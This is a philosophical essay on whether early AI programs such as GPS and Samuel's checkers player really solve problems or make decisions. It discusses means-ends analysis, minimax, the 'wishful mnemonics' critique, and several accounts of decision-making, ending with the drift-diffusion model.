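Suppose the differences are that disc 3, disc 2 or disc 1 is on the wrong peg, with the largest disc ranked as the most difficult. The program compares the start with the target and finds that disc 3 should be on C. It can't apply the operator that moves disc 3 there, because discs 1 and 2 are on top of it. Both have to go to B, since C must be clear for disc 3. The program therefore sets up a subgoal of moving disc 2 to B, but disc 1 is on top of disc 2. Disc 1 would be in the way on B, so it has to go to C temporarily. The program then makes its first move, putting disc 1 on C.

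| Move | Reason for the move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 2, 3 | empty | empty |
| 1. Disc 1 to C | Uncovers disc 2 | 2, 3 | empty | 1 |
| 2. Disc 2 to B | Uncovers disc 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disc 1 to B | Clears C for disc 3 | 3 | 1, 2 | empty |
| 4. Disc 3 to C | Puts disc 3 in its final place | empty | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 5. Disc 1 to A | Uncovers disc 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
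| 6. Disc 2 to C | Puts disc 2 in its final place | 1 | empty | 2, 3 |
| 7. Disc 1 to C | Puts disc 1 in its final place | empty | empty | 1, 2, 3 |

Seven is the smallest possible number of moves. It takes three moves to shift the two smaller discs off disc 3, one to move disc 3, and three more to put the smaller discs back on top of it. In general, *n* discs take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, because each extra disc requires solving the smaller puzzle twice, with one move in between.

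The Paris paper traces a similar run in logic. GPS has to turn "R, and if not-P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so it swaps them. It then finds an "if–then" where there should be an "or". The first rule it tries for changing the connective leads to a subgoal that it rejects, but the second works. One more swap completes the derivation, which takes 16 goals and subgoals in all. With different objects and operators, the same methods prove the trigonometric identity (tan *x* + cot *x*) sin *x* cos *x* = 1 in 33 goals and subgoals.

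Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so the authors added a planning method. GPS can ignore details, such as the order of the symbols and the kinds of connective, solve the simplified problem, and use that solution as a plan for the original one. In the authors' example, GPS couldn't carry out its first plan once it had put the details back, but its second plan worked. They did not guarantee that planning would work, and said that their examples showed too little of the trial and error involved.

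### Comparing the program with students

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted GPS to reach the same results as a person by the same procedure. In 1958 they had proposed that a program could be a theory of one individual's behaviour in one class of situations. Such a theory predicts which problems the individual will solve, how long each will take, and what steps lead to the answer. Reviewing the theory in 1970, Simon and Newell explained that researchers compare the program's behaviour with the person's and revise the program where the two differ.

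Newell and Simon published one such comparison in 1961, in *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*. A student had to turn "if R then not-P, and if not-R then Q" into "not both not-Q and P". He first thought of a rule for keeping one half of the expression and dropping the other, but noticed that he would lose either P or Q, and he needed both. He then looked for a way to remove the "if–then" connectives so that he could use another rule. The program's trace showed much the same steps in the same order.

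Unlike GPS, which tested each half separately, the student used a single remark to dismiss the idea of dropping either half. Later, after applying a rule to both halves, he said he should have applied it only to the left one, and went back to do so. GPS could return to an earlier goal when a method failed, but it had no equivalent of looking back at a step and judging it a mistake. Preston observed that we have no use for saying that computers regret or reconsider. The student did something close to both within a few minutes, as part of solving the problem.

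The similarities are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had designed GPS to fit transcripts of this kind, so a good fit was partly a result of the design. Correct predictions of what new people would do on new problems would be stronger evidence. A person's remarks are also only a partial record of what led from one step to the next.

A record of moves gives even less information. Ruiz and Newell describe two strategies for the Tower of Hanoi. In the recursive strategy, traced above, a person aims to move the largest disc that isn't yet in place, then deals with whatever blocks it. In the other, simpler strategy, a person never moves the same disc twice in a row and never puts a disc back on the peg it has just come from. Someone who follows these two rules and happens to start by moving disc 1 to C will make exactly the seven moves in the table, without using goals or differences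 or looking ahead. An observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell which strategy had produced them.

People also change as they work on a problem. Ruiz and Newell treat the recursive strategy as something people develop while working on the puzzle, whereas GPS has a version of it from the start. Anderson regards means-ends analysis as a good general description of human cognition, but argues that it needs an added notion of strength to explain why people's behaviour varies and why they improve with practice. GPS would go through the same steps each time it was given the same problem. Described coarsely, GPS and the students followed similar procedures on some problems, but the resemblance weakens once the comparison includes how people learn a procedure or notice that they have used it badly.

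### Work that people did before the program started

Simon and Newell made large claims for programs of this kind. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, reports that in 1958 they announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". They predicted that, in the "visible future", machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Moor, a philosopher, objected that there was no strong evidence for this forecast, although he agreed that computers could already solve problems and prove theorems. In a 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues made the narrower claim that a well-organised program of simple processes really can solve problems and that a successful problem solver needs nothing else.

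One objection is that people had done much of the solving before GPS started. They chose the objects and operators, listed the differences, filled in the table and ranked the differences by difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the ranking alone contributes a lot. If disc 1 came first, the program would begin by putting it on C, where it would block discs 2 and 3, and the program would then have to undo that move. A person who realises that the largest disc has to come first has understood the most important thing about the puzzle, whereas people gave GPS this ranking as part of its input.

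The choice of objects can matter even more. For example, can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed? If the objects are partly covered boards and the operators are ways of placing a domino, the search is enormous. But each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. The board therefore has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover it. Almost all the work is in thinking of the colours, and GPS had no way to replace its objects with better ones.

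The Paris paper acknowledges that people gave GPS the table for logic, but says it wouldn't be difficult to write a program that worked out the entries by comparing the two sides of each rule. A rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A", for instance, plainly changes the order of the terms. This is a fair answer about the table, but it doesn't address the ranking or the choice of objects.

A more general reply is that people, too, usually receive their problems and methods from others. The students in the experiments used rules the experimenters gave them to try to reach a formula the experimenters had chosen, and nobody would deny that a student who reached it had solved the problem. The programmers also didn't have to know the answer. They told GPS what kinds of steps it could take and what each was good for, and GPS found a sequence that worked.

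This reply seems right about problems set in a laboratory but less convincing about problem solving in general, because the students could do things that GPS couldn't. They presumably had to notice for themselves which rule would reverse two terms, and outside the laboratory they had spent years working out what was wrong in situations that nobody had formulated for them. The father in the nursery-school example has to recognise that distance is the relevant difference and that the battery is why the car won't work. For GPS to follow the same reasoning, somebody would first have to enter distance, cars, batteries and repair shops in the table. The authors expressed "some hope" that the program might manage everyday reasoning of this kind. They had shown that GPS could solve problems that people had already formulated in detail, which is less than its name suggests, although people do find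 such problems hard.

### Whether anything was a problem for the program

Another objection is that, as GPS's designers defined it, a problem exists only if a problem solver desires some outcome, and it is hard to see what GPS desired. If it failed to reach the target formula, it tried another method or stopped. It was no worse off either way, so on this view only the researchers had a problem.

A functionalist can reply that the main goal in GPS played part of the causal role of a desire. It started the search, determined which subgoals the program set up, and ended the search when the current object matched the target. But a person's desires also compete with one another. A student who wants to finish a proof may want lunch more, or may lose interest because the proof no longer seems worth the trouble. GPS had one main goal at a time, which somebody had typed in, and it had no desires that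 could compete with that goal.

Another possible reply is that the students may not have cared about the formulas either. A sophomore might rearrange symbols for an experimenter for money or out of politeness. But he agreed to take part and could have refused, so even if he found logic dull, he, unlike GPS, wanted something that reaching the formula would help him get.

However, solving a problem probably doesn't require having it. A locksmith solves a problem that belongs to the person locked out. The locksmith does want to open the door, but Ryle's distinction suggests that this desire is part of trying to solve the problem, and that "solved" mainly reports success. GPS had a specified target, didn't have the answer in its memory, and found the answer by a search that could have failed. That seems to be enough to say that GPS solved the problem in the sense of finding a solution, and the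 verb fits GPS better than it fits the bypass that solved a town's traffic problem. It doesn't show that GPS had a problem or was trying to solve one.

Newell, Shaw and Simon could have avoided the difficulty by leaving desire out of their definition. A system would then have a problem whenever it had a specified target and no stored method for reaching it. GPS would easily count as having problems, and so would a program that finds the fastest driving route to an airport. "Solve" would have a technical sense, as "decide" has in the theory of computation, and "GPS solved the problem" would not imply that GPS had wanted anything.

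### Wishful mnemonics

The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought his colleagues were making this kind of inference from the names in their own programs. McDermott (1976) began *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* by admitting that AI had always been "on the border of respectability". In a short review, Ireson-Paine says the paper ridicules three mistakes that McDermott confessed to making himself, including the "wishful mnemonic".

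In programming, a mnemonic is a name that helps people remember what a piece of code is for. It is wishful when it names an ability that the programmer hopes the code has. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples. The computer does the same thing whatever the names are, so they can't be evidence of what the program has achieved. McDermott suggested that a programmer with a routine called UNDERSTAND rename it something like G0034, then see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding.

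GPS was one of his examples. In a passage that C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes, he wrote that by 1976 the abbreviation had become a colourless term for "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but that the full name had "caused everybody a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He proposed the name "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" (LFGNS) instead. The network is the problem space, and the local features are the differences between the current object and the target.

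The charge is strongest against the word "General". GPS was called general because it kept its problem-solving methods separate from the facts about any particular subject, so that the same methods could work in logic and trigonometry. But readers could easily think the name meant that the program solved problems in general. C2 Wiki mentions the Sussman anomaly as one reason for thinking that GPS was less general than it seemed. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the target is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that deals with one part of the target at a time may take C off A and put A on B, but then it has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, it has to take both off A before it can move A. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, but this requires considering both parts of the target together. The difficulty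 doesn't arise in the Tower of Hanoi if someone has told the program to deal with the largest disc first.

Some of the program's other terms pass McDermott's renaming test better than "General" does. If "difference" were renamed G0035, a reader of the code could still work out that the code compares two formulas and records where they disagree. "Goal" does less well, because a reader could tell that the record it names directs the search and that the search ends when the formulas match, but not that anybody wanted them to match.

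McDermott still uses the verb "solve" when he describes GPS, so he was evidently willing to credit it with solving puzzles. He objected to the name because it suggested grander abilities. But a dull name doesn't show that a more flattering one is false. The student who changed one logical formula into another was also searching a network, guided by local features. The renaming test only removes the support that a name seems to give, so we still have to look at what the program did to find out whether it solved anything.

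### Whether such wording misleads readers

McDermott assumes that names affect what people believe. Brooker, Dutton and Mair, in *The new ghosts in the machine*, argue that human-like descriptions of algorithms can be useful or harmless, but mislead people who take them literally. They see no danger in a user who asks "why's it doing that now?" about a program, any more than in a driver who talks about a car without mentioning how the engine works. They think the trouble starts when someone concludes from such talk that the program contains an agent.

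One example Brooker and colleagues use is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They say its developers accept that AlphaGo doesn't know how to play Go, or even that it is playing, yet put "Mastering the Game of Go" in the titles of two papers. They object that "mastery" turns a report of the program's results into a philosophical claim about it, though they don't dispute the engineering. A functionalist would answer that if AlphaGo finds better moves than any human master, it is unclear what more mastery requires. Brooker and colleagues' objection to the titles is stronger than their case about mastery itself, since it is at least odd to say that someone has mastered a game without knowing that he is playing it.

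Their other example concerns responsibility. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and it was soon posting racist messages. People said that Tay had "learned" to do this. Brooker and colleagues point out that one could equally say its designers had failed to filter out users' instructions to repeat racist content. Both descriptions fit what happened, but "learned" directs attention to the chatbot and away from the company. This is a plausible account of how a verb could mislead, but it is a conceptual argument, and Brooker and colleagues don't measure how many readers draw the wrong conclusion.

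Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, surveyed 954 people to test whether describing AI systems in human-like terms increases trust in them. They randomly assigned participants to read one of two versions of descriptions of fictitious AI systems, either with or without human-like terms, and asked how much they would trust the systems. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms. The combination of product type and kind of human-like wording seemed to matter more than whether the description was human-like at all.

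This null result counts against the simple idea that psychological verbs make the public trust a machine more. Because participants were randomly assigned, earlier differences between the groups' attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain it. But the participants judged imaginary products from short descriptions, and people who have used a system for months may react differently. An average can also hide opposite effects, if a phrase such as "the system understands" reassures people about one product and puts them off another. Inie and colleagues suggest that human-like wording may affect different groups in different ways.

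McDermott thought that researchers would overestimate what their programs did because of the names they had chosen, which is also not quite a matter of trust. A survey of the public about imaginary products can't show whether researchers do this. One could test his charge by giving programmers the same code with different names in it and asking them what the program can do. Questions about trust would need to be separate, since someone may believe that a program really understands its users and distrust it for that reason.

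## Whether Samuel's checkers program chose its moves

GPS had one target, and any route to it was acceptable. A checkers player usually has several legal moves and must make exactly one, so it is more natural to say that a checkers program chooses. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote his first such program in 1952. In February 1956 he demonstrated on television a version that learned from experience.

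Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after 8 or 10 hours of practice a computer could play better than the person who wrote its program. He declined to discuss the philosophical side of this, saying only that he wanted the computer to behave in a way that, "if done by human beings or animals", people would describe as involving learning. Like Kurzweil's definition of AI, this wording leaves open whether the machine does the same thing as a person.

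Deciding doesn't require success, so whether the program decided on its moves depends on how it arrived at them, not on how well it played.

### How the program arrived at a move

At the time, nobody knew a method that would guarantee a win or a draw at checkers. Samuel estimated that following every possible path through the game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves. At three choices per nanosecond, this would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries.

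The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead. It worked out all its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, usually at least three moves deep. It looked further if a capture was pending, because counting the pieces halfway through an exchange would be misleading. It never looked more than 20 moves ahead, and it generally took about 30 seconds per move.

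The program then scored each position it had reached by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight that determined how much it counted. Each feature compared the two sides, for example on how many pieces they had, how freely they could move or how well they controlled the centre.

The program worked backwards from the scores on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program, a procedure known as minimax. Heading straight for the position with the highest score wouldn't have worked, because the opponent would have tried to prevent it. Suppose the program has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. An extra piece is worth 4 points and an extra available move is worth 1.

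| Move and reply | Extra pieces | Extra available moves | Score | Score if extra moves count against the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| A, second reply | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B, first reply | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B, second reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Move A could lead to the table's highest score, 5, but the opponent can limit the program to −1. Move B guarantees at least 1, so the program plays B.

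### How the weights changed

In the more ambitious version of the program, Samuel supplied a list of 38 features but let the program set the weight given to each. It used 16 features at a time and replaced those that seemed unimportant with others from the list. To practise, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

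Looking ahead makes a score more reliable, and Alpha used this to adjust its scoring. It saved the score it had given to an earlier position and compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in Alpha's favour should get more weight. Alpha also tracked how well each feature agreed with these corrections. If a feature tended to disagree with them, Alpha reversed the sign of its weight.

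The last column of the table shows the possible effect of such a reversal. If having more available moves counted against the program, the worst result would be 1 for move A and −2 for move B, so the program would play A. Experience could therefore change which move the program made in the same position.

Samuel described an early series of 28 practice games. The program played extremely badly in the first seven. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed a better-than-average player. It still hadn't learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one.

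Samuel did not let the program change the rule that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He said this rule was, in effect, one of the "instructions to the machine defining its task". If the rule were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and practice would only make it better at that game.

### Moor's argument that the program decides

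The philosopher Moor doubted Simon and Newell's forecast about thinking machines, but he thought that Samuel's program made decisions. He distinguished two senses of "making a decision". The narrow sense covers only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a magician. The broad sense also includes what leads up to the selection, such as investigating and evaluating the options.

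Moor argued that Samuel's program can both investigate and evaluate. It finds out which moves are available, evaluates where they lead and selects one on that basis, which he called "a paradigm of decision making". He was answering the objection a sceptic might make that computers decide only in the narrow sense, much as people can use a coin to make a decision, and cannot investigate or evaluate anything. The program's use of a weighted sum makes no difference, he argued, because a person could use the same sum to choose a move, only more slowly.

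Moor's description of the program is accurate, but "investigate" and "evaluate" are psychological verbs too. Someone who doubts that the program decides may also doubt that it evaluates positions rather than just multiplying and adding numbers. If the scoring routine were renamed G0036, as in McDermott's renaming test, a reader of the code could still discover that it gives higher numbers to positions that tend to lead to a win, and that the program makes its move because of those numbers. The numbers have this effect whether or not anyone interprets them, even if, as Searle would say, they are scores only for the people who do. That is a good reason to say that the program evaluates positions, at least in the sense of ranking them by their prospects.

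Moor also considered the objection that only the people who use computers make decisions. He thought this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Having the power means being in the right situation and having the authority. Only one person at a time has the power to make the US president's decisions, though many may have the ability. Voters use a president to make decisions for them, but the president still makes them. Similarly, a computer's owner may delegate decisions to it, and the computer may still be the one that makes them.

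This shows that something used to make decisions can also make them, but Moor still needs his argument about the broad sense to show that the program has this ability. The objection also seems weak in this case because Samuel didn't know which moves the program would make. If the moves had been his decisions, it would be hard to explain how the program played better than he did.

Moor overstated how good the program was. He wrote that it had beaten a champion, though he added that establishing its competence would require a long record of games. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described an improved version as "still unable to outplay checker masters". How well the program played affects how far to trust its decisions, but not whether it made decisions.

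Even Moor did not claim that the program did everything a person does in deciding. He held that such computers are causally, but not morally or legally, responsible for their decisions. He also thought that people should never let computers decide our basic goals and values. Samuel's program met that condition, because it could change how it evaluated almost everything on the board except what counted as doing well.

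### Whether deciding has to be conscious

Nobody thinks the IBM 704, the computer that ran Samuel's program, was conscious. If deciding requires consciousness, the program never decided anything, however well it evaluated its options.

Moor replied that people often decide without being conscious of it. We choose food or clothes without knowing why, and advertisers spend a lot of money trying to find out the reasons. A driver in heavy traffic may make many complicated decisions while thinking about something else. Moor concluded that decision-making does not require consciousness.

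The driving example is persuasive, but it suggests only that a particular decision need not be conscious, which is a weaker conclusion than Moor drew. The driver is still a conscious being who set out on purpose and would start paying attention if a child ran into the road. Something that was never conscious might be unable to decide, just as a stone can't own a house even though a sleeping person can.

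Çağatay (2025), in *What is a Decision*, takes the opposite view to Moor and argues that only conscious decisions are genuine. Genuine decisions must also have a world-to-mind direction of fit, which means that the world is supposed to change to match the state of mind. If someone decides to paint a door green and it stays red, the door has to change, whereas if someone believes that a red door is green, the belief has to change. Çağatay therefore calls settling what is true, and unconsciously settling what to do, pseudo-decisions.

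Samuel's program has something like both directions of fit. Its scores are supposed to match a position's actual prospects, and it corrects them when they don't. When it selects a move, the board has to change to match the selection. So the selection fails Çağatay's test only because it is unconscious.

According to Çağatay, unconscious processes also lack features that are essential to deciding, such as control by the subject and a direct causal connection with the subject's emotional dispositions. Çağatay thus explains what consciousness is supposed to contribute, which makes this a better argument than just insisting on consciousness. But the argument may exclude too much. The distracted driver seems to be in control of the car, and if "decide" doesn't apply to changing lanes in traffic, the word covers much less than most people think. Moor's opponents can accept this result, but they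 are then recommending a stricter use of the word, and the program's failure to meet that stricter standard is no longer an objection to Moor.

### Deciding as forming an intention

Philosophers of action often use "decide" more narrowly than Moor does, for another reason. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, quotes an influential account by the philosopher Alfred Mele, who says that to decide to do something is to actively form an intention to do it. This happens in a moment, and Mele warns against confusing it with any deliberation before it.

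If Mele is right, any decision by Samuel's program would have to come at the end, when it picks the larger of two numbers, −1 and 1, and plays B. This comparison is among the simplest things the program does. The impressive part, looking ahead and scoring positions, would at most be deliberation.

The program's selection of a move has some of the effects of an intention, since it ends the search and leads to the move. But people's intentions usually last, and they restrict what people consider later. A player who has decided to attack on the left will look first for moves that help the attack. Samuel's program begins a new search at every turn and isn't bound by the sequence of moves it predicted earlier.

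An intention doesn't seem to need to last, however. In one of Shepherd's examples, the basketball player Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left in a game in the 1987 NBA Finals. He decided not to shoot because there was too much time on the clock, and he took his shot four seconds later. If an intention can be that brief, the program's selection of a move may be enough like one.

Mele's word "actively" creates a greater difficulty, which applies to people too. Someone who takes a shot is guided by an intention to take it. But before deciding, a person normally intends only to decide what to do, which doesn't specify an answer, so it is unclear what guides the decision itself. Some philosophers conclude that decisions happen to us. Galen Strawson calls most of them a "distinctively rational reflex", and Wayne Wu suggests that deciding is "just the automatic culmination of an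 extended action". If they are right, being automatic doesn't disqualify the program's last step as a decision.

Shepherd resists this conclusion, arguing that people control their decisions through skill in deliberating and through where they direct their attention. Samuel's program does something similar when it searches further along lines where a capture is possible and stops early where one side is clearly winning. But it follows a rule that Samuel worked out by trying many alternatives, and the program cannot discover that it is searching the wrong lines.

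Shepherd also takes up two requirements for deliberation, adapted from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. A system must be able to combine its representations in new ways and to use them without a direct prompt from its surroundings. An animal that could think only about what was in front of it would fail the second requirement. Shepherd adds that deliberation has a goal, which distinguishes it from letting the mind wander.

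The program seems to meet all of these conditions within checkers. It represents positions that have never been on the board, reaches them by combining moves, and searches them for a better result. It can't represent anything outside checkers. Some animals may also have these abilities only in certain settings, which the philosopher Susan Hurley described as "islands of practical rationality". Samuel's program would be a very small island, which seems a better reason to say that it deliberates about very little than to say that it doesn't deliberate.

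### Judgement and having something at stake

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accepted that computers can decide but denied that they can choose. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book, he regarded deciding as a computational activity that people can eventually program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which takes account of non-mathematical things such as emotions. In these terms, Samuel's program decided on its moves but didn't choose them.

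Ordinary English doesn't support Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. If anything, it is more natural to say that someone chose a card from a pack than that they decided on one. A lexicon for research on free will by Haggard, Mele and colleagues gives "choosing or deciding to do something" as a single example of an action that need not involve bodily movement. Weizenbaum was giving the words new meanings to make a point about judgement.

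Weizenbaum was thinking mainly of judges and psychiatrists. In a passage that Moor quotes, he allows that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but says they will always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", because a computer's intelligence is alien to human concerns. Moor answered that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer that never has an infection might still be good at treating infections.

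Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could show which ones led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. This answers Weizenbaum's claim that the bases must always be unacceptable, at least if "bases" means the reasons the program can give. Samuel's program gave no reasons, but Moor thought this mattered less in checkers, where a player's record of wins and losses is usually enough to judge by.

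Weizenbaum's distinction does identify one thing the program lacked, even in checkers: the ability to choose its own goal. A mother playing her six-year-old may see the winning move and make a weaker one, because the child is close to tears or a longer game would be more fun. Samuel's program could also play to lose, but only if somebody changed the sign of its most important term.

In *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Alva Noë goes further than Weizenbaum and says that computers don't play games or even compute. He thinks Turing and his successors saw only one side of games, their clear rules and settled criteria for winning. Games are also contests that test their players. A child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves, and Noë argues that the possibility of such distress is part of what makes chess a human game. He writes that computers "make moves in the spaces opened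 up by our concerns" but have no concerns of their own.

Noë also argues that people never just follow the rules of an activity. They struggle with it, criticise how they and others do it, and end up changing it. Pianists have to adapt their hands and posture to the piano, and make music partly by resisting its constraints. Samuel's program revised how it evaluated positions, which is a limited form of criticism, but it couldn't find checkers dull or propose a better rule.

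Samuel's program arguably did not play checkers in the full sense that a person does, since Alpha was not disappointed when it lost to Beta. But it could still have chosen its moves, because choosing a move doesn't require playing. A bystander asked for advice may pick a move for one of the players without caring who wins. He must care about something, even if only about being polite, but that concern didn't affect which move he picked, so it is hard to see why it would make his selection a choice.

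### The intentional stance and a table of moves

Dennett's approach avoids many of these questions by starting from prediction. One could try to predict the program's next move from the physics of the computer, or from the program's design by reading Samuel's code. Dennett pointed out that a game-playing machine is often easier to predict from what he called the intentional stance. One assumes that the machine wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then works out what a rational player would do. An opponent who knew nothing about the weights in Samuel's program could still predict that it would avoid a move that let him jump two of its pieces.

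Dennett held that a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them, in people or in machines.

McCarthy defended a similar way of speaking. He suggested that even a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He admitted that thermostats are simple enough to understand without mentioning beliefs, but thought them a useful case for working out when such descriptions are legitimate. The philosopher Eric Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, also attributes meaningful states to thermostats, arguing that we can't explain what a system computes without interpreting its states.

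Even if McCarthy is right that a thermostat has beliefs, it doesn't seem to choose, because it never considers more than one option. If it "believes" the room is too cold, it turns on the furnace without first representing what would happen if it left the furnace off. Samuel's program represents the results of both A and B before it plays B. Having beliefs in McCarthy's undemanding sense is therefore not enough for choosing, which also depends on what the machine does with them.

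The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation using a lookup table, like the one that replaced a whole brain in Churchland's example. The table contains a sensible reply for every course the conversation could take up to a certain length. A similar machine could play checkers using a list of every possible position and the move Samuel's program would make in it after it stopped learning. No one could build such a list in practice, but the machine would make the same moves as the program without looking ahead, scoring anything or comparing one move with another.

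The intentional stance works equally well for both machines because they make the same moves. If predictability is all it takes to want to win, the table wants to win as much as the program does, which most people find hard to accept. A defender of Dennett can reply that such a table is impossible to build, so any real machine that plays well in a huge range of positions must have some way of working out its moves. This is a good reason to treat successful prediction as evidence about what happens inside a machine, but a defender who gives it concedes that something inside the machine matters.

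Moor's two senses of deciding give a clearer result. The table decides in the narrow sense at most, because it delivers one move out of several. It doesn't decide in the broad sense, because it doesn't investigate or evaluate anything. Somebody had to do that first by running Samuel's program to fill in the table. Dietrich makes the same point about arithmetic, arguing that a device that looks up products in a stored grid does not multiply, because whoever built the grid had to have the products already.

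But a program that looks up a stored result can still be choosing. Samuel had a simpler version of his program save positions from earlier games together with their scores, and it eventually stored more than 53,000. If a saved position came up at the end of a three-move search, the program used the saved score. That score already took account of the next three moves, so the program in effect looked six moves ahead. It still compared its options, and it had worked out the saved scores itself. A person who plays an opening from memory, having analysed it years ago, has also chosen the move. Block's table doesn't choose, because it has never evaluated anything.

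### Dietrich's argument that neither people nor computers decide

Most of these writers assume that people make decisions, but disagree about whether machines do. Dietrich argues that if computationalism is true, meaning that cognition in both people and machines consists in computing functions, then neither makes decisions.

Dietrich starts with what he takes to be the ordinary view of deciding, using his own choice between writing his paper and watching football on television. He considers how relaxing, enjoyable and fulfilling each would be, and what he owes to himself and others. His duty to write outweighs the other considerations. On the ordinary view, he hasn't decided until he also exercises his will, because he could recognize this and still not write.

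On the computational view, his mind runs a procedure with a branch: if duty outweighs the desire for fun, work on the paper; otherwise, watch football. The next step follows automatically from the comparison. The procedure and its starting state entirely determine what happens, so there is "nothing for the will to do". Samuel's program works the same way. Once it has found that B guarantees 1 and A only −1, there is no step left at which it could hesitate.

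Dietrich suggests that a decision feels like a struggle when two goals interfere with each other, such as watching football and doing one's duty to write. Each time duty comes out ahead, the goal of watching football reduces the importance of duty and runs the comparison again, and the goal of writing does the opposite. The procedure could loop until some other part of the mind interrupted it, perhaps by picking an option at random. This might feel like agonising over a decision and finally making an effort of will. Dietrich offers this only as a plausible explanation, to show that computationalism could account for hard decisions, which might seem to be evidence that the will is real.

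The argument depends on the premise that deciding requires an act of will beyond evaluating the options and acting on the result. If computationalism is true, it implies only that this additional act doesn't take place. Someone who thinks deciding consists of evaluating options and acting on the result can accept everything Dietrich says about branching and conclude that both people and computers decide. Dietrich writes that automatic control and branching "capture everything there is to the notion of deciding". If they do, it is odd to conclude that nobody decides. When physicists discovered that tables are mostly empty space, most people concluded that solid things can be mostly empty space, not that tables aren't solid.

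Dietrich's evidence for the premise is mainly his description of how deciding seems to him, which he presents as what everyone ordinarily thinks. Moor's examples suggest otherwise, since people say they decided what to wear without remembering any effort of will. Some philosophers objected that Dietrich had merely given another argument for determinism, which they could answer with a defence of free will. He replied that he was trying to explain cognition scientifically, and that if an explanation can do without the will, it should. That is a reason to leave the will out of psychology, but it doesn't establish whether "decide" ever referred to it.

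Weakness of will gives Dietrich's premise some support. Mele and others think that people sometimes judge one option to be best and freely decide on another, as when someone concludes that she ought to go to bed but starts another episode of a show. If so, deciding involves more than acting on an evaluation. Dietrich would say that she must really have ranked the episode first. Either way, she can act against her own considered judgement, and Samuel's program can't, because it always plays the move with the best guaranteed score. But a person who never suffered from weakness of will would presumably still make decisions, so the program's consistency doesn't by itself show that it made none.

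## Fruit flies and the mathematical model of a decision

Moor compared Samuel's program with a human player by asking whether both investigate and evaluate. Psychologists can make a more exact comparison for very simple choices, because a model predicts how long people take and how often they make mistakes. The same model fits the choices of fruit flies. The philosopher Carrie Figdor takes this as strong evidence that flies make decisions in the same sense as people, which raises the question of whether a machine that the model fits does too.

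### How the model works

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed the drift-diffusion model from experiments on people, many of them college students. In a typical task, someone sees two blurred pictures and presses a key to show which one contains a face. People make more mistakes when they hurry, and extra blurring makes them slower and less accurate.

The model explains this by supposing that people collect evidence a little at a time. Any single glimpse may mislead them, but the errors tend to cancel out over many glimpses. *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, a paper on how flies' neurons might do this, compares the process to engineers averaging a signal over time to reduce noise.

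Suppose the face is in the left-hand picture. A running total of the evidence starts at zero, rises with each sign that the face is on the left and falls with each sign that it is on the right. On average it rises at a rate *v*, which is higher when the pictures are clearer, but random noise of size *s* also pushes it up and down. If the total reaches +*a* first, the person correctly chooses left. If it reaches −*a* first, the person chooses right, which is a mistake. The threshold *a* represents how much evidence the person requires before choosing. Two formulas follow:

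Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

Average decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power *x*, and the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The table gives some results, with time in arbitrary units.

| Case | *v* | *a* | *s* | Chance of a correct answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
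| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| More evidence required | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| Harder task | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Doubling the threshold cuts mistakes from 12 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the decision takes two and a half times as long. In the harder task, the person is slower and makes more mistakes.

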